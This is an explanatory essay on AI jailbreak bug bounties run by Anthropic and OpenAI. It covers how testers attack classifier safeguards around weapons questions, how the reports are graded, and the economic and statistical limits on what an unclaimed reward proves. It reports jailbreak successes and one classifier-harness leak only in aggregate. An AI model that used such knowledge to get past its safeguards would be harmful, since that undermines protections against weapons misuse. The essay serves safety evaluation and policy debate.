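# Bug bounties on unreleased AI models as evidence of safety before deployment

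## How reward programmes for unreleased models work

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, try to stop those models from helping with certain tasks, such as making a biological weapon. Before releasing a new model or safety system, a company may invite outsiders to attack it and pay those who reach a set target. Such a programme is called a bounty, a practice AI developers adopted from software security. Anthropic, which makes Claude, announced a bounty on an unreleased safety system in August 2024. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has run similar bounties since July 2025. A developer can cite the outcome when it releases the system, but people disagree about how strongly it supports a claim of safety.

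### Jailbreaks and safeguards

A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. A narrow jailbreak unblocks little more than one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a whole class of forbidden requests.

Most of the bounties discussed here pay for universal jailbreaks, which in effect turn a protected model into an unprotected one. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's reasons in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They had in mind a person without scientific training who wants to carry out a long and dangerous technical process. That person cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, so they need the model to be reliable. They also need detailed help with nearly every step, so a trick that works on a single question would leave them stuck at the next one.

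Each programme sets its own test for a "universal" jailbreak, so "no universal jailbreak found" means something slightly different in each. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* (2024) defined a jailbreak as universal if it got answers to a set number of harmful questions. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) required a single prompt, entered in a fresh chat, to produce answers to all ten questions. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) also required that the prompt not set off the company's moderation system. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept that condition and cut the list to five questions.

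Safeguards are measures meant to prevent users from getting harmful outputs from a model. OpenAI describes its own as layers that include training the model to refuse, adding classifiers around it, and finding and disrupting abuse afterwards. Rules about who gets access to the model are also safeguards.

A classifier is a separate AI system that reads requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Sharma and colleagues tested a design with two classifiers. One reads the user's request. The other reads the model's answer as the model produces it, updates its estimate of harm with every word or word fragment, and cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples it generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also turns away more harmless users.

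### How a bounty differs from other tests

Red teaming is any organised attempt to break a system to learn its weaknesses, and a bounty is one way to pay for it. A salaried red team is paid whether or not it finds anything, while bounty testers are paid only for qualifying flaws. An employer can assign its red team to a particular part of the system and knows how many hours the team worked. Bounty testers choose their own line of attack and stop when they like, so the company has to work out afterwards how much effort they put in.

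Developers also use red teaming. Before the 2024 bounty, Anthropic had outside organisations and individuals red-team an earlier type of classifier. OpenAI released GPT‑6 Astra in September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for the model reports internal and external jailbreak testing, as well as automated red teaming, in which software generates the attacks.

An open competition admits anyone who signs up and usually has a fixed pot of prize money. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading developers. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that Anthropic's public contest drew 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions, and paid a total of $55,000 to four teams.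 Bounties in this field are more selective, because the company running the bounty vets applicants, and it often requires secrecy.

Software bug bounties, which are older, pay for security flaws in code, such as a fault that exposes other people's data. Anthropic runs one and rejects any report that lacks the detail its staff need to reproduce the problem. A flaw in code is usually in a specific place, and an engineer can correct it and check that it has gone. A jailbreak exploits behaviour that a model learned in training, so there may be no single line to correct. A jailbreak can also succeed only partly, because the model's answer can give away a little or a lot.

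For a long time, many software programmes explicitly excluded jailbreaks, as Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, noted in Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Companies still handle jailbreaks and software vulnerabilities separately. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities, alongside its existing Security Bug Bounty. The rewards also differ. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings in its bug bounty, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. This is more than three times its top reward for a biology jailbreak.

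### One programme, step by step

Sharma and colleagues described Anthropic's 2024 programme in enough detail to follow it from the first application to the retest.

Applications were open for about a week, and 800 people applied. The form asked about their experience and included open-ended questions. Anthropic used its model Claude 3 Opus to score the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and selected the highest scorers. It invited 405 people in all, including six who came by other routes. They ranged from newcomers to full-time bounty hunters, and most had jailbroken models before. Many of them did little or no testing. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 as active, which required only 15 or more queries, with at least three blocked by the classifiers.

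Anthropic's 2024 call contains no confidentiality terms, but the rules of its standing programme, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, require every participant to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Testers may reveal that the programme exists and that they take part in it. They need permission to reveal any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has since fixed, as well as the test questions, how the classifiers work, the models under test or the names of other testers. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements for its 2025 programmes cover all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications, which limits what outsiders can check.

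The 2024 testers used Anthropic's API or web console to attack a prototype that added new classifiers to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model already on the market. Anthropic explained the system's architecture to them. In the standing programme, testers get free use of a copy of Anthropic's most advanced deployed model with its classifiers, provided they use it only for authorised red teaming.

All participants tried to get the model to answer the same ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With a fixed list, graders can measure how universal a jailbreak is by counting the questions it gets answered, but the result depends on which questions are chosen. More than 30 reports contained a passing answer to the easiest question, and only four contained one to the hardest. Anthropic's later campaigns used eight questions, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++*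 (2026).

A tester who thought they had found a jailbreak reported it through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other organisations. The report had to include the message IDs so that staff could retrieve the exchange and confirm it had taken place.

**Grading.** To judge an answer, Anthropic needed to know what a model without safeguards would have given away. It put each question to a version of the model that it had trained only to be helpful, and drew up a scoring sheet from the key points in the replies. A second model then compared each submitted answer with the sheet. An answer passed if it earned at least half the average score of the unprotected model:

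score of the answer ≥ 0.5 × average score without safeguards

If the unprotected model averaged 10 points out of 12, for example, an answer with 5 points would pass. Testers learned which of their answers had passed and, for most of the programme, could try once more. Sharma and colleagues considered this generous, because a real attacker without expertise would get no such feedback. One weakness of the sheet was that some testers collected points with long or loosely related answers that, on inspection, would have been much less useful to someone trying to do harm.

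Anthropic's reward rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000 a report. It paid out $95,000 in total, including almost $3,000 for filling in a survey about hours worked. The total comes to roughly $20 per estimated hour of testers' work. OpenAI's 2025 programmes instead offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, $10,000 for the first team to answer all ten questions with several prompts, and smaller discretionary sums for partial success.

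One report at first looked like a complete success, but Anthropic traced it to a fault in the software around the classifier that let a short stretch of text through after the classifier had flagged the answer. The prototype was also so strict that it would have refused about 44% of normal traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic then developed a new version that was cheaper to run and much less likely to refuse harmless requests.

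To retest the system, Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the programme's prompts against several versions of it. About 14% of the attacks succeeded against refusal training alone, compared with 0.5% when both of the original classifiers were in place. Even fewer succeeded against the improved classifiers, which refused about 1.7% of normal traffic. Sharma and colleagues cautioned that no tester had targeted the improved version. Replaying old attacks can confirm that the developer has fixed the known weaknesses, but a tester who studies the new system may find others. OpenAI also checked GPT‑6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, and added new rounds of automated attacks.

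### What a programme produces

The simplest output of a reward programme is a count of valid reports. In 2024 testers filed 113 reports. Reviewers excluded 28 of them because 17 were not applicable, nine attacked the wrong subject and two had been replaced by resubmissions. That left 85 for analysis.

Anthropic measured severity by how many questions a report answered and in how much detail. Other programmes judge severity differently, and Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is.

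Tester-hours, the total time that testers spent attacking the system, are harder to establish than they look, because nobody clocks in. Sharma and colleagues cut the usage logs into time slots of equal length and counted every slot in which a tester had sent at least one query. The estimate is then

total hours = length of a slot × number of active slots

They chose the slot length that best matched the hours 69 testers reported in the survey. This gave an estimate of 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active tester. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary is the low end of that range. Testers may still have overstated their hours, and the estimate counts a newcomer's hour the same as a specialist's. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also counts queries, and it excludes users whose queries the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less, since they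 may not have been red teaming.

A programme can also end in a null result, meaning that no one reported a qualifying flaw, so whether a result is null depends on what qualifies. In the 2024 programme, no report succeeded on all ten questions, so none counted as a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic still paid tens of thousands of dollars for partial successes.

### Which programmes test anything before release

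A developer can release a model and its safeguards at different times, so "unreleased" may apply to only one of them. Anthropic (2025) announced its second programme in May of that year, with unreleased classifiers protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already public. OpenAI (2026) turned its GPT‑5.5 bounty into an ongoing private programme in July and doubled the top reward. The table sets out the terms of seven programmes.

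| Programme | System tested | Already public? | Goal | Top reward | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Prototype classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Model yes, classifiers no | Universal jailbreak, ten weapons questions | $15,000 | No terms in the call |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Model yes, classifiers no | Universal jailbreak on weapons topics | $25,000 | No terms in the call |
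| Anthropic, standing programme | Latest live model and classifiers; now and then future classifiers | Mostly yes | Universal jailbreak, set of biology questions | $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Yes | One prompt, ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | GPT‑5 | Yes | One prompt, ten biology and chemistry questions, no moderation triggered | $25,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
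| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT‑5.5 in the Codex Desktop app | Probably | One prompt, five biology questions, no moderation triggered | $25,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, July 2026, ongoing | GPT‑5.6 and later models; GPT‑5.5 until 27 July | Not stated for GPT‑5.6 | Universal jailbreak, preset biology challenge | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |

OpenAI stated in both of its 2025 calls that it had already deployed the model. Testing of ChatGPT agent began on 29 July, twelve days after the call. OpenAI did not say in its GPT‑5.5 call whether it had deployed the model, but Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) listed the GPT‑5.5 system card on the day applications opened. Developers normally publish a system card, which reports a model's capabilities and safety tests, when they release the model, so the testing probably came after release.

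The ongoing programme could in principle cover unreleased models. OpenAI promised to tell participating researchers about changes in scope, and they have signed non-disclosure agreements, so outsiders may never learn which models they attacked or when.

Only two programmes in the table clearly tested something unreleased, and in both cases it was the classifiers. None of the seven announcements includes a promise to give testers a model that the public could not yet use. Anthropic's standing programme does allow occasional tests of future classifiers, and a bounty also preceded the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

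If a developer learns of a serious jailbreak before release, it can still delay the release, tighten the classifiers or restrict access, and the public has had no chance to exploit the flaw. A bounty that starts after release can guide repairs and inform later decisions, but its results cannot have informed the decision to release that model. The two kinds of programme can run close together, as Anthropic's did in May 2025. The company presented the first as a way to stress-test the protections that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for developing and deploying more capable models, might require for future models. That programme closed the same month, and on 22 May, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it opened a successor to test the classifiers on that model.

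After such a programme, a developer has a number of reports, some measure of their severity, an estimate of the hours spent and perhaps an unclaimed reward. People disagree about what the developer can conclude from these results when it decides whether to release the model. Some count an unclaimed reward as evidence that the model is safe, while others think it proves very little. Still others value the bounty mainly for the repairs it prompts and as one input to a wider safety argument.

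## The case for: an unclaimed reward shows that the safeguards are costly to break

The argument for treating an unclaimed reward as evidence of safety comes from software security and is more than twenty years old. Buyers could not tell a secure product from an insecure one, so they had no reason to pay extra for security and developers had little reason to provide it. Anderson and Moore observe in *Information Security Economics* that in some cases even the seller did not know how secure the product was. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Stuart Schechter (2002) proposed finding out by offering money to anyone who could break the product.

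### Cost to break

Schechter defined a system's cost to break as the "lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability". The expected cost includes the cost of failed attempts. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) gives an example from a search for software flaws by Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The run that found one much-publicised flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which of a thousand runs would succeed. Together, the thousand runs cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, or very roughly $400 to $800 per finding.

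Cryptographers already reasoned this way when they compared the estimated cost of an attack, using the cheapest equipment and the best known methods, with what the attacker stood to gain. A system that costs $1,000 to break can protect $100 from a thief, unless the thief can spread that cost over ten or more thefts.

For more complicated systems, Schechter suggested measuring the cost with a reward, R. Anyone who can find a flaw for less than R makes a profit by reporting it. The developer pays for each new flaw, repairs it and keeps the offer open until the reports stop. At that point, probably nobody can find another flaw for less than the reward:

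cost to break ≥ R

A claimed reward instead gives an upper bound on the cost of breaking the safeguards, because a criminal could have bought the flaw from the tester for the same price. For example, Anthropic's public contest paid four teams a total of $55,000, and each payment is an upper bound on the cost of reaching that contest's targets.

Schechter's main precedent was the security company RSA, which offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break the keys used in its encryption. He thought the resulting lower bound on the cost of breaking the keys might have helped persuade the industry to adopt RSA's system.

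He developed the scheme further in *How to Buy Better Testing* (2002). Andy Ozment's *Bug Auctions* (2004) analysed this version as an auction in which testers compete to sell flaws to one buyer. The reward starts low, rises until someone claims it and then drops back. A tester who waits for a higher reward risks losing it to someone else who finds the same flaw. The developer therefore gets an estimate of the cost to break without overpaying for easy flaws.

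Under the scheme, the developer also holds the product back until the reward has gone unclaimed for some time. In Ozment's invented example, the reward starts at $100 and reaches $436 after two weeks without a report, and the company then starts selling the product. It keeps offering a reward and advertises the amount as the level of security it can vouch for.

The same reasoning applies to a language model. Suppose a developer offers $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased system and admits several hundred experienced testers, and a month later nobody has claimed the money. If one of them could have broken the system with $5,000 worth of work, that person passed up a profit of $20,000. More likely, none of them could. Someone with no scientific training, the attacker Anthropic had in mind when it designed its classifiers, would probably find it even harder. A tester who doubts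 that the system is hard to break can also refute the claim by collecting the reward.

### What other markets would reveal

A reward programme is one kind of vulnerability market, an arrangement in which people pay for information about flaws or bet on whether someone will find them. Economists are interested in these markets partly because the prices indicate something about how secure a product is. *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) describes a case in which two or three hacker groups were apparently selling a way to exploit a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows for $4,000. The flaw may have cost more than that to find, since a seller can sell the same exploit many times.

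Rainer Böhme compared five such markets in *A Comparison of Market Approaches to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2006): rewards for breaking a product, auctions, brokers who buy flaws and alert their subscribers, insurance against attacks, and "exploit derivatives". An exploit derivative is a pair of contracts, one that pays out if nobody finds a flaw in a program by a set date and one that pays out if somebody does. If people can trade the contracts, the prices should reflect what traders as a group believe about the program.

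Böhme found both derivatives and insurance acceptable but preferred derivatives as a timely indicator, though he stressed that his assessment was qualitative. An unclaimed reward gives only a lower bound on the cost of a jailbreak, such as "more than $25,000". The price of a derivative could show whether informed people put the chance of a jailbreak at 2% or at 40%. However, a reward is much easier to set up, and it gives people a direct reason to look for the flaw.

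### Why outsiders' failure counts

Supporters of bounties give more weight to a failed search for jailbreaks by outsiders than to one by the company's own staff, partly because outsiders are less likely to share the developer's assumptions. In *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024), Marcel Böhme writes that a developer reads code to make the intended features work, while an attacker looks for behaviour that nobody intended. His example is a 2024 hacking contest in which one man, Manfred Paul, broke into all four major web browsers, including Google's Chrome, even though Google has a red team with an outstanding reputation.

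A varied crowd of researchers also helps. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) reports that each researcher has more and more trouble finding further bugs, but newcomers may see what others have missed. The people who wrote a classifier's list of forbidden content may test it mainly against the kinds of request they had in mind, a habit that outsiders don't have.

A bounty also gives outsiders a financial reason to find fault. They earn nothing by reporting that all is well, whereas a consultant on a fixed fee is paid even for a reassuring report and may hope for another contract. Marcel Böhme argues that a system nobody has a reason to attack may only look secure, and that a bounty supplies that reason. He even calls a bounty an "economic guarantee of security".

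Many people wanted to remove Apple's restrictions from their iPhones, and for several years hackers managed it within weeks of each new model. By 2022 it had become much harder. Two specialists explained that a level of access that had once been enough was now only the first step. Because the demand had been there all along, the extra work hackers needed was good evidence that Apple's defences had improved.

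A developer could compare how hard successive systems are to break by offering the same reward on each. Ozment thought such comparisons were the real value of a reward, because the sum is usually small next to the value of everything a widely used product protects. If testers claim a $25,000 reward on one model and fail to claim it on the next, the second is probably harder to break.

AI developers have changed their bounty terms too much for a clean comparison. OpenAI offered the same $25,000 for three systems in a row but changed the task each time. Anthropic has raised its top reward, but it has also changed its questions and classifiers. If the larger reward goes unclaimed, that supports a higher minimum estimate of the cost of breaking the safeguards, but for a different task.

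### When the inference holds

An unclaimed reward shows that the safeguards are costly to break only if enough informed people took part. The cost to break is the cost of the cheapest attack by anyone, but a bounty tests only its participants. Schechter wanted to invite the general public, whereas AI companies vet their testers. They have good reasons for this, but the person best able to break the system may never apply, or may refuse to sign the non-disclosure agreement.

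Inviting more people does not necessarily solve this. In the model in *Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes*, people join only if their search cost is below a threshold. Even an unlimited crowd may miss a flaw unless some members can search at no cost or benefit from the search itself. A larger pool can also lower the chance of discovery, presumably because each person expects to be less likely to win.

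Participants must also expect to receive the reward. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023), seven of the bounty hunters interviewed considered the published reward table a poor guide to what they would earn. Some of this doubt may be about the company, which decides whether a report qualifies. Ozment proposed that a trusted third party hold the prize money and judge the reports.

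Another condition is that the tester does not gain more by selling or exploiting a flaw than by reporting it. Otherwise, the developer will not hear about the flaw. This is a real problem in software, where *Economic factors of vulnerability trade and exploitation* (2017) reports that prices in a criminal market matched or exceeded those in legitimate ones. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) models the condition mathematically and finds that a bounty for severe flaws is workable only while the advantage of malicious over honest hacking stays within certain limits.

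A biology jailbreak probably has fewer rich buyers than a way into someone's phone, which helps the case for bounties on AI models. But some testers may value public credit more than money, and they can't receive it under a non-disclosure agreement. Ozment recommended that developers publicly credit testers for their finds as part of their reward. He also warned that a tester can report a flaw and still sell it to someone else before the developer fixes it.

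Finally, the bounty's goal has to match the harm people fear. OpenAI's main prizes in 2025 were $25,000 for success with a single prompt and $10,000 for success with several, but a real attacker would not care how many prompts it took. If both prizes went unclaimed, the relevant lower bound on that attacker's costs would be $10,000.

Even if a bounty sets the right goal, an unclaimed reward is weak evidence about attackers who are not motivated by money. Ozment argued that a product could safely protect information worth no more than the unclaimed reward, because a rational criminal would rather take the reward than risk prison. That reasoning does not apply to someone who wants to cause mass deaths. In their case, the unclaimed reward shows only that an attack would take skill or money, which may still stop someone who has neither.

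That protection weakens if one person can do the work for everyone else. Schechter's thief could not spread the cost over many thefts, but someone who finds a universal jailbreak can use it repeatedly or post it online, where others can get it almost for free. The number of potential attackers therefore matters as well. *Economics of Software Security* (Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, 2005) measures a program's security strength by the expected cost of finding a vulnerability, but treats the risk to its users as also depending on the number of adversaries.

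### How long a tester should keep trying

The bound rests on the decisions of individual testers, so it helps to work through one. A tester who cares only about money should continue as long as

chance of success × reward > value of the time needed

Someone who values their time at $100 an hour and thinks they have a 2% chance of winning $25,000 should spend no more than five hours trying, because the attempt is worth $500 to them. At the same odds, a $50,000 reward would justify up to ten hours.

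A bound of $25,000 is consistent with an attempt of only five hours. A 2% chance of success in five hours is about 0.4% an hour. At that rate, a jailbreak would take 250 hours on average, which would cost $25,000 at $100 an hour. A tester who considers the attempt barely worthwhile has in effect estimated that a jailbreak would cost about as much as the reward.

But the tester's 2% is a guess about an unfamiliar system. Suppose the true chance of success in five hours is 10%. The average cost of a jailbreak is then about $5,000, a fifth of the reward. A tester who believes the chance is 1% will not think five hours worthwhile, and may not start. If the others are equally pessimistic, the reward goes unclaimed even though the system is cheap to break. An unclaimed $25,000 reward therefore puts only a weak lower bound on the cost, because testers may have searched at length and failed, or may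 have thought searching was pointless.

Competition reduces a tester's expected reward. OpenAI's 2025 programmes paid the full reward only for the first universal jailbreak. If our tester would succeed 2% of the time but expects someone else to succeed first in half of those cases, the chance of being paid the full reward drops to 1%, and the time worth spending on the attempt falls from five hours to two and a half.

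Testers may work for longer than this. Active testers in Anthropic's 2024 programme spent an estimated 26 hours each, for a top reward of $15,000. If their time was worth $100 an hour, that effort would be worthwhile financially only if they had at least about a 17% chance of winning the full reward. They may have been optimistic, valued their time at less, counted on payment for partial results or simply enjoyed the work. A failed search of that length is better evidence than you would expect from the calculation alone.

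The bound can also go out of date, because it holds only if attacks still cost about as much as they did during the programme. The Mythos Preview figures show how cheap an automated search for software flaws has become. If software can search for jailbreaks as cheaply, a reward that once bought ten hours of an expert's time could pay for hundreds of automated attempts, and an old unclaimed reward would be weak evidence of what an attacker must spend today.

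### Would better pay strengthen the evidence?

Supporters can answer that these are faults in the pay, which a developer could correct by raising the reward, paying for partial finds or paying testers for their time.

OpenAI has partly done this. In July 2026 it doubled its top biology reward to $50,000, for both GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.6. On the assumptions above, that raises the time worth spending from five hours to ten. OpenAI also switched to an ongoing programme, which may help as much as the money. Ozment pointed out that testers have to learn a product before they can attack it, but they do this once and can use what they learned in later rounds. Someone who studied the safeguards on GPT‑5.5 has less to learn before attacking GPT‑5.6.

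OpenAI pays more for the most serious software flaws. It raised its maximum security bounty from $20,000 to $100,000, SecurityWeek reported in *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. Then, in November 2026, it more than quadrupled its typical rewards for medium, high and critical findings, according to Pogorelec. It also added bonuses for good reports and loyal testers, which can bring the top payment to $172,000. The public Safety Bug Bounty, by contrast, pays up to $7,500, as Tom Quinn reported.

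Private brokers offer far more. Marcel Böhme cites prices of $2.5 million to $3 million for a complete, lasting way into a phone, and one broker's offer of $20 million. The table applies the same 2% chance and $100 an hour to each reward, but the real odds will differ between kinds of target.

| Reward | Maximum payment | Value at a 2% chance | Hours worth spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | $7,500 | $150 | 1.5 |
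| OpenAI biology bounty before July 2026 | $25,000 | $500 | 5 |
| OpenAI security bounty, critical flaw in a core product, before bonuses | $30,000 | $600 | 6 |
| OpenAI biology bounty since July 2026 | $50,000 | $1,000 | 10 |
| OpenAI security bounty, exceptional critical flaw, before bonuses | $100,000 | $2,000 | 20 |
| OpenAI security bounty, exceptional critical flaw, with bonuses | $172,000 | $3,440 | 34 |
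| Broker's price for a complete way into a phone, low end | $2.5 million | $50,000 | 500 |

OpenAI now pays more for a biology jailbreak than it pays, before bonuses, for an ordinary critical flaw in ChatGPT, so it does not treat such a jailbreak as minor. But a software tester who finds a lesser flaw may still earn something under a published scale, while payment for partial success in the biology programme is at OpenAI's discretion and so is hard to count on.

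The security bounty also shows that OpenAI is prepared to pay well over $50,000 for a single finding. By Schechter's reasoning, a developer can claim that its safeguards cost a given amount to break only if it is willing to offer a reward of that amount. A confident developer could afford to offer a much larger reward. If it put the chance of a successful claim at 5%, a $1 million reward would cost it $50,000 on average. The average cost would actually be higher because a reward that large would attract more effort, but the developer needs that effort for an unclaimed reward to be meaningful evidence.

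Raising rewards has limits. Ozment noted that a developer must keep paying if people report many separate flaws in a rush, which could make the guarantee expensive. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* argues that software defenders cannot beat attackers on price alone. That objection is weaker for biology jailbreaks if they have fewer rich buyers.

If testers can rely on being paid for partial finds, a long search is less risky for them. Suppose our tester has a 2% chance of $50,000 and also a 20% chance of $2,000 for a lesser result. The attempt is now worth $1,400 on average, or 14 hours of work. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) develops another option, which is to plant a flaw for testers to find. Testers would then have some chance of being paid even if the system had no other flaw.

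Paying by the hour deals most directly with the problem of pessimistic testers. At $100 an hour, $25,000 buys 250 hours of work, whatever the testers think of their chances. But they are then paid even if they find nothing, so they lose the incentive that made a bounty attractive. A developer could combine the two, with an hourly fee to keep people searching and a large prize to give them a reason to succeed.

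## The case against: finding nothing proves little

Better pay would keep testers searching for longer, but sceptics doubt that even a long search that finds nothing is good evidence of safety. Their reasons come mostly from the study of ordinary software, where engineers faced the same question decades earlier.

### Why testers cannot prove that flaws are absent

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Edsger Dijkstra (1970) asked how anyone could know that a circuit in his university's computer correctly multiplied any two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Testers can therefore try only a tiny sample, and they may miss whole classes of awkward cases. Dijkstra concluded that people can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

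Dijkstra was overstating it a little. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* gives one exception, a function with so few inputs that a tester can try every one. Language models have far too many possible inputs for that. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows more than 300 times as many four-word prompts as there are multiplications in Dijkstra's example. His remedy was to structure programs so that someone could demonstrate that they are correct. But a language model learns its behaviour in training, so developers still depend heavily on trying prompts and seeing what happens.

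A developer could give up on proof and ask only for a high probability that the system will hold. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how far testing alone can take you towards that. They had in mind requirements such as the one for airliners, which allows less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer started with no opinion about its reliability. Then

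chance of a further t hours without failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for some time without failure has even odds of running for the same time again without failure. A thousand clean hours therefore give even odds of another thousand, and even odds of a billion hours would take a billion hours of testing. An observer who starts with a strong belief in the program can get better odds, but most of the confidence then comes from that belief. In one example, someone who wants even odds of a million hours without failure but can test for only a thousand has to more or less believe from the start that the program will last a million hours.

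Those failures happen by accident, whereas an attacker goes looking for them. Ross Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, imagined a large program with a million bugs, each so obscure that a tester would need a billion hours on average to come across it. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the British Army's computers, has the benefit of 10 million hours a year. With so many bugs to stumble on, Paddy should find about one a year:

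1,000,000 bugs × 1,000 hours ÷ 1,000,000,000 hours = 1

By the same calculation, Brian finds about 10,000 bugs a year, or 1% of the total, so the chance that he has found Paddy's bug is only 1%. Anderson gave these figures as 100,000 and 10%, which are ten times too high given his assumptions, and correcting them strengthens his point. Brian does 10,000 times as much testing as Paddy but would need about 69 years for an even chance of finding that bug.

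The argument works only if there are many flaws. If the program had ten such bugs instead of a million, Paddy would have to wait about 100,000 years to find his first. Nobody knows how many universal jailbreaks a protected model contains. Anderson also allowed that one repair might remove many bugs, as a new compiler can, and retraining a classifier may do the same for jailbreaks. Still, his example shows how a developer can fix many flaws and miss the one that an attacker finds.

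### The rule of three

Statisticians can put a number on how much a clean record rules out. Suppose each of n independent attempts has the same chance p of success. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

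p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The rule of three estimates how high a failure rate could still be when a series of tests finds no failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 520 prompts without a harmful answer, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 0.57%, or about one in 174. At any higher rate, 520 prompts would produce at least one harmful answer more than 95% of the time.

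A similar rule works for hours. If testers find jailbreaks at a steady rate of r an hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−rT). Setting this at 5% gives

r ≈ 3 ÷ T

The upper limit on how often testers could find a jailbreak falls slowly as they search without finding one. To show that testers would need at least 100,000 hours on average to find a jailbreak, a developer would have to pay for 300,000 hours of testing that found none. At roughly $20, the hourly cost of Anthropic's 2024 bounty, that is about $6 million.

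### Anthropic's 2024 bounty and the public contest

Anthropic's 2024 bounty ran for about two months, and its 183 active testers spent over 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate of finding one is 3 ÷ 3,000, or one per 1,000 hours. Using the central estimate of 4,720 hours of testing lowers that limit to about one per 1,600 hours.

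The null result also depended on how Anthropic defined success. Nine reports passed more than six of the ten questions when an answer needed only half the detail of an unprotected model's. When Sharma and colleagues required the full detail, no report passed more than five, and the most successful tester passed six across all their reports combined.

In February 2025, Anthropic put a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week and invited anyone to break it. The contest had eight questions, all about chemical weapons, and an automatic grader told participants whether their answers passed. On the third day, Anthropic began offering $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants who passed at least one question together spent about 3,700 hours on the contest.

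At the upper limit of one find per 1,000 hours, 3,700 hours would produce 3.7 finds on average, so the earlier null result was compatible with up to about that many. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 45% chance (3,000 ÷ 6,700) that 3,000 clean hours will be followed by another 3,700, so a successful attack was slightly more likely than not before the contest began. With 4,720 earlier clean hours instead of 3,000, the chance of a successful attack is still 44%.

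Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one participant's jailbreak universal and another's borderline, partly because the second participant had to feed in pieces of the answer to the last question. The other two each used several jailbreaks, according to HackerOne. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

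Finding one or two universal jailbreaks in 3,700 hours is easily compatible with the 2024 result. The contest used different questions and had different participants, so it did not refute that result. But if Anthropic had planned a five-day contest, it would have had a second null result.

### Tests of the next-generation classifiers

Anthropic later tested four classifier designs with paid testers and published the results in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it produced passing answers to more than five of eight questions, and as universal if it answered all eight.

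| Design | Model protected | Queries by testers | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate classifiers for request and answer | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier: reads the answer together with the request | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage: a cheap classifier passes suspicious exchanges to a better one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
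| Production: the first stage reads the model's internal activity | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

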